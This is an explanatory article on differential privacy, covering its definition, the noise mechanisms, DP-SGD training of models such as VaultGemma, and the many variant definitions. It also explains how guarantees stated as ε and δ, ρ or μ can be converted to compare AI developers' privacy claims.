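# The Many Definitions of Differential Privacy and the Comparability of AI Developers' Privacy and Safety Claims

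## What does a differential privacy guarantee promise?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a randomised computation can change when one unit of the input data changes. The computation can be as simple as counting survey answers or as complex as training a language model. Researchers formally defined DP in 2006, and *SoK* (Desfontaines and Pejó, 2019), a survey of the field, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau among its adopters. A DP guarantee comes with a number, epsilon (ε), which measures privacy loss. The smaller epsilon is, the less anyone can learn about a single unit from the output.

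If two AI developers each announce a model trained with "epsilon = 2", a reader can't conclude from the announcements alone that the two models protect people's data equally well. The first developer may have protected everything that any one person contributed, while the second protected individual passages of a few hundred words, so someone who wrote a hundred such passages gets far less protection from the second. The developers may also be using different definitions, since Desfontaines and Pejó counted about 225 notions derived from differential privacy.

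### From removing names to adding noise

Organisations that publish data about people have long relied on removing names and other identifiers. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched sex, postcode and date of birth in public voter rolls against a "de-identified" database of medical records and identified individual patients, including the governor of Massachusetts. Near and Darais (2023) recount the case in the draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* and cite Sweeney's finding that those three details uniquely identify 87% of the US population. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final guidelines, with more precise wording, in March 2025.

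Publishing only totals can still reveal facts about individuals. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a medical database that answers two questions: how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Each answer covers a large group, but subtracting the second from the first shows whether Mr X has the trait. A curator could try to refuse such pairs of questions, but a refusal can itself reveal information.

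Differential privacy relies on randomness, and Dwork and Roth sketch why it must. If the answer of a computation without randomness depends on the data at all, then some two datasets give different answers. If the first dataset is changed into the second one row at a time, the answer must change at some step. The datasets just before and after that step differ in a single row, so an attacker who knows every other row can use the answer to tell which of the two versions of that row is in the data.

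### The definition

A mechanism is the randomised computation to which a guarantee applies, such as a noisy count or a training run. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ by one unit, and a neighbouring rule fixes what that means: adding or removing the unit, substituting another for it, or blanking it out. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

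Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any outcome, such as a model completing a sentence with that person's phone number. The probability with the record in the data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small allowance δ (delta). The same limit holds with the two datasets swapped. Since e is about 2.718, an epsilon of 0.1 lets the probability grow by a factor of about 1.1, and an epsilon of 2 by a factor of about 7.4.

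The probabilities in the definition come only from the mechanism's random choices. The guarantee holds regardless of how the data arose or what else an attacker knows, so a linking attack like Sweeney's can gain no more from the presence of the target's record than epsilon and delta allow.

The guarantee is called pure DP when δ is zero and approximate DP when δ is above zero. Delta allows rare outcomes that break the e^ε limit, so it has to be tiny. Near and Darais describe a mechanism that publishes the full record of one person chosen at random from n. It satisfies approximate DP once δ exceeds 1/n, even though it violates someone's privacy every time it runs. Dwork and Roth call values of δ around 1/n "very dangerous" for this reason.

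### A worked example

The oldest DP mechanism, randomised response, dates from 1965, four decades before differential privacy was defined. For example, a researcher might want to know how many people have broken a certain law. Each respondent flips a coin in private. They answer truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

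A lawbreaker says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a law-abiding respondent does so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and it is the same for "no" answers with the roles reversed. So e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0. Neighbouring datasets here differ in one respondent's true answer.

The researcher can still estimate the share of respondents who have broken the law. If 200 of 1,000 have, the researcher should expect about 150 "yes" answers from them and 200 from the other 800, or 35% in all. Doubling that share and subtracting 50 percentage points gives the true 20%. But the researcher learns little about any single person. Someone who thought a respondent had a 10% chance of being a lawbreaker would raise that to 25% after hearing "yes".

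### Epsilon as a limit on an attacker

Imagine an attacker who sees the output, knows that it came from one of two neighbouring datasets, and has to guess which. The false positive rate is how often the attacker says "the record was there" when it was not; the true positive rate is how often the attacker says so when it was. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that (ε, δ)-differential privacy is equivalent to a pair of limits on this guessing game. One of them is

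true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ,

and the other is its mirror image, which limits how reliably the attacker can rule a record out. Both must hold for every strategy, however much computing power the attacker has.

In the survey, then, an attacker who tolerates a 5% false positive rate can reach a true positive rate of at most 15%. The attacker can reach this limit by randomly accusing one in five of the people who said "yes". This accuses 3/4 × 1/5 = 15% of the lawbreakers and 1/4 × 1/5 = 5% of everyone else.

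The same arithmetic gives a preliminary interpretation of the two developers' announcements. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a 5% false positive rate can identify at most 37% of the units that were in the data. At the same false positive rate, that limit rises to 95% at ε = 3 and above 99.99% at ε = 10, where the guarantee rules out almost nothing. These limits assume the best possible attacker and the worst possible pair of datasets, and real attacks usually identify far fewer units. Near and Darais report a rough consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments have found that values near the top of that range do not always provide meaningful protection.

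### Where the noise comes from

For numerical results, the usual approach is to compute the true answer and add random noise. The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, the most that one unit can change the answer. A head count has a sensitivity of 1 because adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise drawn from a distribution that peaks at zero and has a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. The noise's probability density falls by a factor of e for each scale's distance from zero. If one person's data shifts the true answer by the full sensitivity, the density at any output therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as pure DP requires. The resulting error can be small. Dwork and Roth calculate that if the US census published counts for 10,000 first names at ε = 1, there is a 95% probability that no count would be off by more than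 about 12, in a country of over 300 million people.

The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from a bell curve. It gives only approximate DP, because the ratio between the heights of two shifted bell curves grows without limit far out in the tails, and δ has to cover those rare cases. One amount of noise satisfies the definition for infinitely many pairs of ε and δ, so different epsilons can describe the same mechanism. By the standard formula, noise with a standard deviation ten times the sensitivity gives ε = 0.5 with δ of about 3 in a million, and also ε = 0.9 with δ of about 2 in a billion billion.

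Two properties, composition and post-processing, make it possible to build large systems from differentially private mechanisms. Composition limits the total privacy loss when several mechanisms run on the same data. At worst the epsilons and deltas add up, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 1, and finer rules often give a lower total. Post-processing means that anyone can analyze or transform the output without weakening the guarantee for the original data, as long as they do not use that data again.

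### Training a model

A neural network learns through stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The training program takes a batch of examples, calculates the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its errors (the gradient), makes a small adjustment, and repeats this many thousands of times. Adding noise only at the end would be hopeless, because nobody has a useful limit on how far one example can shift the final parameters, and noise for the worst case would destroy the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out what became the standard method, DP-SGD, which limits and blurs each example's influence at every step:

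1. The program draws a random batch, including each example independently with the same small probability. An example that is absent from a batch loses no privacy in that step.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C down to C. This clipping caps the sensitivity, since no example can now contribute more than C to the sum.
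3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, divides by the expected batch size, and adjusts the parameters accordingly.
4. A privacy accountant, which is a calculation and not a person, turns the sampling probability, the noise level and the number of steps into an overall ε and δ.

The
 accounting method can greatly change the published epsilon. Abadi and colleagues analyzed a run of 10,000 steps, each sampling 1% of the data, with noise four times the clipping length and δ at one in 100,000. The best earlier composition theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their own accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run. In the guessing game, that lowers the ceiling on true positives from nearly 100% to about 18%, though the model and its actual privacy are the same. A stated epsilon is a proven upper limit, so two developers with equally private models can publish different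 epsilons because one of them used a looser proof.

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, is a large-scale example. Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (2025) trained it from scratch with DP-SGD for 100,000 steps, on batches of about 518,000 text sequences, and state a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 in *VaultGemma*. The noise and clipping made the model less useful, and by their comparison it is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

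Abadi and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows the training procedure, can inspect the model's parameters, and may even control all the rest of the training data. The guarantee therefore still holds after a model's weights are published. It also holds whatever users later do with the model, by the rule on processing after release.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits how much including your data can reveal about you. Others may still learn facts about you from other people's data. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may raise his premium because of this finding. This harms him, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so differential privacy does not count it as a leak of his information. Desfontaines and Pejó call this the causal reading,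 which compares the results when one record changes and the others stay fixed. Similarly, a language model with a strong DP guarantee can predict a good deal about a stranger from their job and home town, using patterns supported by thousands of other people's texts.

This limit is reasonable, since a study would be pointless if it revealed nothing about people in general. But it means that "differentially private" is not the same as "will not reveal anything personal", and a developer who uses the first phrase to suggest the second is overstating the guarantee.

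The guarantee also covers only the mechanism's output. If an organisation publishes both noisy and exact statistics from the same records, the noise does not protect the exact ones. Near and Darais point out that theft of the raw data completely nullifies the guarantee for that dataset.

For AI developers, this gap most often lies between pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general text, and fine-tuning, in which it learns from a smaller specialised set. A developer can apply DP-SGD only during fine-tuning and truthfully report a small epsilon. Sinha and colleagues warn that this creates "a false sense of security", because the model may already have memorised personal details from the pretraining text, and private fine-tuning does not erase them. If one of the two developers reached ε = 2 this way, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, which is a small part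 of what the model learned from.

### The five parts of a complete claim

A reader who wants to know what "epsilon = 2" means has to find out five things:

- the definition and its parameters
- the unit of privacy
- the neighbouring rule
- which data and releases the guarantee covers
- whom people must trust with the raw data

Much of this is uncontroversial among practitioners. The "deployment card" in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) has fields for the unit of privacy, the parameters and the trust assumptions. But *We Need a Standard* (2025) notes that existing public registries do not always label the unit clearly.

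VaultGemma's documentation is unusually complete, so it is a useful example. It reports approximate DP with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This δ is close to one over the number of protected units, which are sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the 13 trillion tokens in the training set make roughly 13 billion such sequences. A δ of that size would be alarming for a mechanism that might publish a record outright. DP-SGD does not fail this way because it adds noise at every step, which is a reason to read δ together with the mechanism. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) treats any single pair of ε and δ as an incomplete report, since the full trade-off curve between the attacker's two kinds of error carries more information.

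The unit of privacy is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can span several sequences, and a document that enters the training mix more than once counts separately each time. Someone whose writing fills ten sequences therefore has a weaker guarantee than the headline figure. Under the "zeroing-out" rule, the neighbouring dataset has one sequence blanked rather than removed. The guarantee covers the pretraining text and the released weights, but not the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Sinha and colleagues took the tokenizer from earlier Gemma models and describe it as non-private.

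The fifth part, trust, depends on where the noise is added. In the central model, one organisation collects everybody's raw data and adds noise to what it releases. DP-SGD normally works this way, including for VaultGemma, where Google had the raw text and the guarantee protects against people who see the model. In the local model, each person randomises their own data before handing it over, as in the coin-flip survey, so even the collector never sees the raw data. The inequality is the same in both models. Desfontaines, in the PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, leaves the distinction out of a catalogue of definitions because it concerns the context and not the formal property.

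Readers therefore cannot tell from epsilon alone which model a developer used, though the practical difference is large. In the earlier survey of 1,000 people, with ε ≈ 1.1, randomised response typically misses the true number of lawbreakers by 20 to 30 people. A trusted curator who collected honest answers and added Laplace noise to the total would miss by about one at the same epsilon, but would also hold a list of who had admitted breaking the law.

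## Why are there hundreds of definitions, and how do they relate?

The figure of about 225 notions comes from a literature search that Desfontaines and Pejó ran four times between November 2018 and September 2021. They entered four queries, such as "differential privacy" together with "new definition", into two academic search engines and got about 1,000 hits. They sorted these by hand and added definitions they already knew or that experts suggested. To qualify, a definition had to make the attacker's abilities clear and stop that attacker from learning some protected property.

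The count includes every definition that its inventors presented as new, so it contains some duplicates. For example, several groups independently defined personalized DP, in which each person has their own epsilon. Three different definitions also share the name "Bayesian DP".

In the first published version of the survey (2020), Desfontaines and Pejó put the number of definitions at about 200. Nobody appears to have repeated the search since they last ran it. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci, 2025) says only that there are "over 200 different flavors" and that the number is growing. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026), for example, introduces a new family of definitions, based on game theory, that includes several existing kinds of DP as special cases.

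### Seven ways to change the definition

In its original form, DP protects every person equally, for every possible output, against an attacker who knows all the other records and has unlimited computing power. Desfontaines and Pejó divide this guarantee into seven parts, which they call dimensions, and classify the newer definitions by the parts they change.

One dimension is how to quantify privacy loss. For a single output o, the loss is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities under two neighbouring datasets:

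L(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ).

Pure DP caps this loss at ε for every output, while Kullback-Leibler privacy caps only its average across outputs. Kullback-Leibler privacy therefore allows a rare output to reveal a lot, as long as most outputs reveal little.

Researchers can also change the neighbouring rule. In social network data, edge-DP hides a single friendship, while node-DP hides a person and all their friendships.

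A third possibility is to vary the privacy loss between people. Personalized DP lets a cautious user have a smaller epsilon than everyone else. That epsilon must not depend on the user's data, because the definition does not keep the epsilon secret.

Other definitions assume an attacker with less background knowledge. Suppose a city publishes the exact number of votes for a candidate. An attacker who knows how everyone else voted can work out the last vote by subtraction, but one who knows little about the other voters learns almost nothing about any one person's vote. Under noiseless privacy, this uncertainty counts as protection, so publishing an exact total can satisfy the definition.

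Changing the formalism means describing the attacker's gain in different mathematical terms, sometimes without changing the protection at all. Indistinguishable privacy, for instance, is pure DP rewritten as a limit on belief. An attacker who starts out thinking that a record is in the data with probability p can end up with a probability of at most

e^ε · p / (1 + (e^ε − 1) · p).

With ε = ln 3 and p = 10%, the limit is 25%, as in the coin-flip survey.

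The sixth dimension is the baseline for measuring the attacker's gain. In a social network, friends' records can reveal information about a person even if that person's own record is missing. Zero-knowledge privacy therefore requires the output to reveal little more than an attacker could learn from a chosen kind of aggregate statistic computed without that person's record.

Finally, computational DP protects only against attackers with realistic computing power, as most of cryptography does. This helps when several organisations compute something jointly without showing each other their data. When a single organisation holds the data and answers questions about it, the weaker guarantee often brings no significant benefit.

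The number of definitions multiplies because researchers can combine changes from different dimensions. Pufferfish privacy changes both the neighbouring rule and the attacker's background knowledge, and one definition in the survey changes five dimensions at once. If each of the seven dimensions had just three options, say the original, a weaker one and a stronger one, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 possible definitions. A high count is therefore to be expected, and it is poor evidence that practitioners disagree about what privacy means.

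### Extensions, variants and why people made them

An extension contains the original definition as a special case. Approximate DP is an extension because it becomes pure DP when δ is zero, and personalized DP is one because it becomes pure DP when everyone has the same epsilon. A variant changes some aspect of the original, usually to make it weaker or stronger. Kullback-Leibler privacy is a weaker variant. Free lunch privacy is the strongest variant that changes the neighbouring rule, because it treats any two datasets as neighbours. Its output has to look almost the same whatever the data, so the output is nearly useless.

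According to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), most of these definitions relax or reinterpret the original instead of introducing a fundamentally new idea of privacy. Researchers proposed some of them because pure DP can require too much noise. Others are meant to simplify the arithmetic, since some ways of measuring privacy loss give a much tighter total over a long training run. Some researchers also want to model a more realistic attacker.

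Correlated data is a harder problem. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical dataset where one patient may have infected relatives, who then infected others. Even if that patient's record is removed, the relatives' records still give strong clues about the patient. The data holder could treat everyone who might be connected as one unit, but might then need to add enough noise to hide the whole dataset.

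Pufferfish privacy is an attempt to deal with this. The data holder lists pairs of secrets, such as "Bob has cancer" and "Bob does not have cancer", and a set of beliefs that an attacker might hold about the data, including beliefs about how records are connected. The output must not change the attacker's odds between two paired secrets by more than a factor of e^ε.

### What "stronger" means

Desfontaines and Pejó call definition A stronger than definition B if every guarantee under A, whatever its parameters, implies some guarantee under B, and every guarantee under B follows from A with some choice of parameters. Without the first condition, every extension would count as stronger than the original definition, because some choice of parameters always turns it back into the original.

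Pure DP is stronger than approximate DP because any mechanism that satisfies pure DP at some ε also satisfies approximate DP at the same ε with any δ. The reverse is not true, since a count with Gaussian noise satisfies approximate DP but does not satisfy pure DP at any ε. However, this ranking applies to the definitions and not to particular mechanisms, so a mechanism with pure DP at ε = 10 may protect people much less than one with approximate DP at ε = 1 and a tiny δ.

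Some pairs of definitions imply each other once their parameters are converted. Desfontaines and Pejó call such definitions equivalent, though they are not identical. For example, mean-concentrated DP limits the average privacy loss and how widely the loss spreads around that average. Zero-concentrated DP (zCDP) requires the loss to be concentrated around zero, and its usual form has a single parameter, ρ. A mechanism with an average loss of 0.5 and a spread of 1 satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.5. A zCDP guarantee can also be converted to mean-concentrated DP, though the published formula gives the spread only up to a constant factor.

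For other pairs, neither definition implies the other. Random DP applies the limit of pure DP to randomly drawn datasets and lets it fail for a small share of them, on the grounds that very unrealistic datasets need no protection. Suppose ten people each answer "yes" or "no" at random, and a neighbouring dataset has one randomly chosen answer flipped. A mechanism reports, without noise, whether everyone said "yes". Its output is the same for both datasets unless one of them is all "yes", which has a probability of 1/512. So it satisfies random DP with ε = 0 and a failure share of 1/512. But it does not satisfy approximate DP for any δ below 1, because when all ten people say "yes", changing one answer always changes the output.

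Conversely, a count of the "yes" answers with Gaussian noise satisfies approximate DP but not random DP, because flipping an answer always changes the true count and the privacy loss then has no upper limit. In pairs like this, neither definition implies the other, so the ordering is only partial and no single ranking can include all the definitions.

Ranking becomes harder still when definitions differ in several ways at once. In *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025) examine the US census, which must publish each state's population exactly. They call such exact figures invariants and adapt DP by comparing only datasets that agree on them. Publishing more invariants reveals more, but they prove that extra invariants can never raise a given mechanism's epsilon and may lower it. If the invariants determined the entire dataset, the census bureau could publish every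 record at ε = 0.

If one set of invariants is strictly more detailed than another, such as population counts by block instead of by county, the more detailed set clearly gives less protection. If neither set contains the other, someone has to judge which exact figures are more revealing. Bailie and colleagues write that few tools exist for comparing guarantees that differ on several dimensions. They liken comparing epsilons across such definitions to comparing the face values of banknotes in different currencies.

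### Consistency checks

Daniel Kifer and colleagues proposed two privacy axioms that any sensible privacy definition should satisfy. The first, post-processing, says that transforming the output must not break the guarantee, as is the case with DP. The second, convexity, says that if two mechanisms satisfy the definition, then choosing between them at random with fixed odds should satisfy it too.

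Probabilistic DP fails both tests. It requires the privacy loss to stay below ε except with probability δ. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) points out that people sometimes mistake approximate DP for this definition. The difference is visible in a mechanism with three possible outputs, with ε = ln 2 and δ = 1%:

| Output | Probability with the record | Probability without it |
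|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 25% |
| C | 49% | 75% |

Only output A breaks the limit of a factor of 2, and it occurs at most 1% of the time, so the mechanism satisfies probabilistic DP. If someone relabels A and B as a single output, that output has a probability of 51% with the record and 25% without it. The ratio is 2.04, so an output that breaks the limit can now occur 51% of the time. The mechanism no longer satisfies probabilistic DP at these parameters, even though the relabelling only removed information. It still satisfies approximate DP, because 51% is exactly 2 × 25% + 1%.

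Mean-concentrated DP also fails the post-processing test, and researchers proposed zCDP to fix this. So two definitions can be equivalent in strength even though only one passes the test.

The ten "yes" or "no" answers show how random DP fails convexity. One mechanism reports whether everyone said "yes", and another reports whether everyone said "no". Each breaks the limit in one draw out of 512, which is acceptable. A mechanism that flips a coin to choose between them can reveal either case, so it breaks the limit in one draw out of 256, which is more than the definition allows.

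Composition is a separate property, and probably the most important one in practice. Desfontaines and Pejó show that definitions which assume an attacker with limited knowledge do not, in general, compose. Bai and colleagues give a severe example for Pufferfish privacy and similar definitions. Their mechanism publishes the real dataset beside a fake one drawn at random from the attacker's prior beliefs, with a secret true in one and false in the other. After a single run, the attacker cannot tell which is real, so the measured loss is zero. But the mechanism draws a new fake on every run while the real dataset stays the same, so a few runs can expose the entire database.

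Bai and colleagues prove that a Pufferfish mechanism can prevent this, and have its epsilons add up, only if it also satisfies inequalities like those of differential privacy. They also describe a related result by Blanc and colleagues. Under certain axioms, some of them about composition, an approximate DP mechanism can replace any private mechanism with almost no loss of accuracy on statistical tasks with independent records. The axioms are so restrictive that even pure DP violates them. Still, both results suggest that many of the other definitions are less of an alternative to DP than they appear, at least for anyone who needs to use the same data more than once.

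A definition can pass both tests and still be unsafe. Approximate DP passes them and composes, but *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations* (Bailie, 2026) calls it "nonsensical" because it permits a mechanism that publishes the whole dataset with probability δ. This objection is weaker against mechanisms such as DP-SGD, which always add noise.

### The few definitions used to train AI models

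Developers who train AI models with DP rely on a handful of closely related definitions:

- **Pure DP** is too strict for standard DP-SGD, which uses Gaussian noise.
- **Approximate DP** is the form in which developers usually publish their guarantees, as Google did for VaultGemma.
- **Rényi DP** caps a weighted average of the loss. A parameter, α, sets how much weight the most revealing outputs get, and as α grows without limit the definition becomes pure DP.
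- **zCDP** applies the Rényi cap for every α above 1 at once, and lets the cap grow in proportion to α. The single parameter ρ is the rate of growth.
- **f-DP** limits the attacker's whole trade-off curve, meaning the best the attacker can do at each false positive rate.
- **Gaussian DP** is the special case of f-DP in which the attacker's task is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves a distance μ apart.

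These definitions differ in how they quantify privacy loss and, for f-DP and Gaussian DP, in the formalism. None of them changes the assumptions about what the attacker knows, and any of them can be used with any unit of privacy. A single training run can satisfy several of them at once. A developer may well use Rényi DP to add up the loss over thousands of steps and then publish the total as approximate DP, with a loss of precision that depends on the numerical conversion. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, a system that uses the similarities among these definitions. Programmers can prove a program private under an abstract version of DP and then replace that version with a specific one.

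Deployments outside AI show a similar concentration. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan designed a form for describing any use of DP and filled it in for 21 real deployments. They list pure, approximate, zero-concentrated, Rényi and Gaussian DP as examples of definitions. Desfontaines and Pejó found that definitions that assume a less knowledgeable attacker see little practical use, probably because the protection disappears if the assumption is wrong. They found no sign that anyone uses the definitions in the "relative knowledge gain" dimension outside theoretical papers.

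The 225 definitions include duplicates, restatements and many proposals that no developer has used. The few that matter for training are mostly different ways of measuring the same thing, so the number of definitions is weak evidence that AI developers' privacy claims can't be compared.

The neighbouring rule is the important exception, since Desfontaines and Pejó found that practitioners very often change it to suit their data. Schneider and colleagues complain that companies present DP as one ironclad guarantee whatever unit and scope they have chosen, and that some advertise it without disclosing those choices. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the "flavor name" field on their form should be called "privacy measure", which would be more accurate because a label such as "zCDP" identifies how a developer measured the privacy loss but not whose loss it was.

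## Can guarantees stated in different forms be put on one scale?

If two developers protect the same unit under the same neighbouring rule, but one publishes an ε and a δ and the other a ρ or a μ, their claims differ only in the measure of privacy loss. Researchers have worked out conversions between these measures, so a reader can usually put both claims on one scale. However, some conversions lose most of the information about the mechanism. A single pair of ε and δ, the form in which developers usually publish, often leaves out much of it.

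### Three measures of one mechanism

When a head count is released with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is ten times the sensitivity, an attacker who knows everyone else's record sees one noisy number. It comes either from a bell curve centred on the count without the target or from the same curve shifted up by one. The centres are 0.1 standard deviations apart, and this distance is the parameter μ of Gaussian DP, which Dong, Roth and Su introduced in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019).

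The attacker's best strategy is to pick a cutoff and say "the record was there" whenever the number lies above it. For a 5% false positive rate, the cutoff has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the lower centre. If the curves were one standard deviation apart, 26% of the upper curve would lie beyond that cutoff, so the attacker would catch 26% of the records that were there. In general, a mechanism satisfies Gaussian DP with parameter μ if every attacker obeys

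true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + μ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse calculation. The mechanism itself need not use Gaussian noise. Dong, Roth and Su consider μ ≤ 0.5 a reasonable amount of privacy and write that μ ≥ 6 promises almost nothing.

Gaussian DP compares a mechanism's trade-off curve, which gives the attacker's best result at each false positive rate, with a curve from a standard family in which only μ varies. The mechanism's curve may have a different shape from those in the family.

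Zero-concentrated DP (zCDP) limits the privacy loss L directly. A mechanism satisfies it with parameter ρ if, for every α above 1,

(1/(α − 1)) · ln E[e^((α − 1)·L)] ≤ ρ · α,

where E is the average over the mechanism's random choices. For Gaussian noise the two sides are equal at every α when ρ = μ²/2. The noisy head count therefore has μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.005. It also satisfies approximate DP with ε = 0.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵, according to a table by Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

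### Adding up the losses

These measures follow different rules when several mechanisms run on the same data. If an organisation publishes 100 such head counts, each with fresh noise, the totals are:

| Measure | One count | Rule | 100 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate DP | ε = 0.34, δ = 10⁻⁵ | add the epsilons and add the deltas | ε = 34, δ = 10⁻³ |
| zCDP | ρ = 0.005 | add the rhos | ρ = 0.5 |
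| Gaussian DP | μ = 0.1 | add the squares and take the square root | μ = 1 |

All three totals are valid, but the one for approximate DP is nearly useless. Converting to approximate DP only at the end gives a much tighter bound, since μ = 1 corresponds to ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

The Gaussian rule has a square root because independent errors partly cancel when averaged. An attacker who averages 100 noisy versions of the same count shrinks the noise by a factor of 10, the square root of 100. The two bell curves are then 10 times as far apart relative to the remaining noise.

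Under pure DP, 100 steps at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10, which looks much worse than the μ = 1 that results from 100 Gaussian steps at μ = 0.1. Most of this difference comes from the rules for adding up. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez and colleagues prove that every mechanism with pure DP also satisfies Gaussian DP, with

μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)).

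At ε = 0.1 this gives μ = 0.125 per step, so the 100 pure DP steps satisfy Gaussian DP with μ = 1.25. An attacker with a 5% false positive rate can then detect at most 35% of the records. If we knew only the total of ε = 10, that limit would be above 99.99%.

Approximate DP also has finer addition rules. But computing the best possible total for steps with different pairs of ε and δ is #P-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient exact method. Privacy accountants therefore work with more detailed descriptions of each step and produce a pair of ε and δ only at the end.

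There are two main kinds of accountant for DP-SGD. Rényi accountants add up weighted averages of the privacy loss, as zCDP does. "Lossless" accountants track the whole trade-off curve or something equivalent to it. Researchers have generally expected lossless accountants to give lower values of ε, but Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found exceptions when every batch has a fixed size and neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record. An accountant represents each training step by a worst-case pair of output distributions. A lossless accountant must use a pair that is bad enough for every possible attack threshold. A Rényi accountant can use a pair that is bad enough for only one value of α, so the pair can sometimes be less pessimistic. Bok's new Rényi method gives the lower ε for some training settings but not others, so developers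 who want to publish the lowest provable ε may have to try both kinds of accountant.

### What a conversion costs

The simplest conversion from zCDP to approximate DP is a formula that Bun and Steinke proved in 2016. As *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups* (2026) states it, zCDP with parameter ρ implies approximate DP with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

for any δ above zero. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the result is ε = 5.3. The 100 noisy head counts have exactly that ρ, but a calculation that uses the Gaussian shape of the noise gives 4.4. The formula has to cover every mechanism with ρ = 0.5, including less private ones.

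The choice of conversion method affects the ε that gets published. Desfontaines keeps a list of DP deployments on the blog *Ted is writing things*, and one entry covers a dataset about links that people shared online. The dataset's overall guarantee for 96.6% of users is ρ = 0.0728, or ε = 1.69 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The publishers calculated that ε directly from the mechanism. Converting from ρ with Bun and Steinke's formula would have given 1.90.

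The relation ρ = μ²/2 holds for Gaussian noise but not for every mechanism, so a zCDP parameter ρ can't always be converted to a Gaussian DP parameter μ by taking √(2ρ). For the coin-flip survey, the exact zCDP parameter is ρ = 0.549, and the formula gives μ = 1.05. At a false positive rate of 25%, that would limit the attacker to a true positive rate of 65%. But an attacker who accuses everyone who says "yes" has a false positive rate of 25% and a true positive rate of 75%. The correct value is μ = 1.35.

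Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, worked out the best conversion that is safe for every mechanism. First solve ρ = t · tanh(t/2) for t, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Then

μ = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(1 + e^(−t))).

No smaller μ would be safe, because randomised response with ε = t, a generalisation of the coin-flip survey, reaches this limit exactly. The resulting μ always lies between √(πρ) and √(8ρ), or about 1.8√ρ and 2.8√ρ. For Gaussian noise the true μ is about 1.4√ρ, so converting a Gaussian DP guarantee to zCDP and back at most doubles μ.

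The losses arise from reducing a curve to a single number, for example by replacing the Rényi curve with the straight line ρ · α and publishing only its slope. *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a proof that the complete curves for Rényi DP, approximate DP and f-DP contain the same information under a symmetry assumption. Two developers who publish full curves can therefore compare them without loss, whichever of the three definitions they use. But few readers would want to interpret a curve, and most announcements contain one or two numbers.

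### What a single ε and δ can hide

The published ε for Gaussian noise depends on the choice of δ. For μ = 1, Kulynych and Honkela list ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, 4.9 at 10⁻⁶, 5.3 at 10⁻⁷ and 5.8 at 10⁻⁸. Researchers differ in how they choose δ. Some set it somewhat below one over the number of records, and others use a cryptographically small value. Under the first convention, a developer with a larger dataset must publish a higher ε for the same protection.

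Comparing epsilons alone can rank two mechanisms in the wrong order. Gomez and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31). At a 10% false positive rate, an attacker can identify at most 49% of the records in the first case and 51% in the second. The difference is small, but a reader who looked only at the epsilons would expect a large one in the opposite direction.

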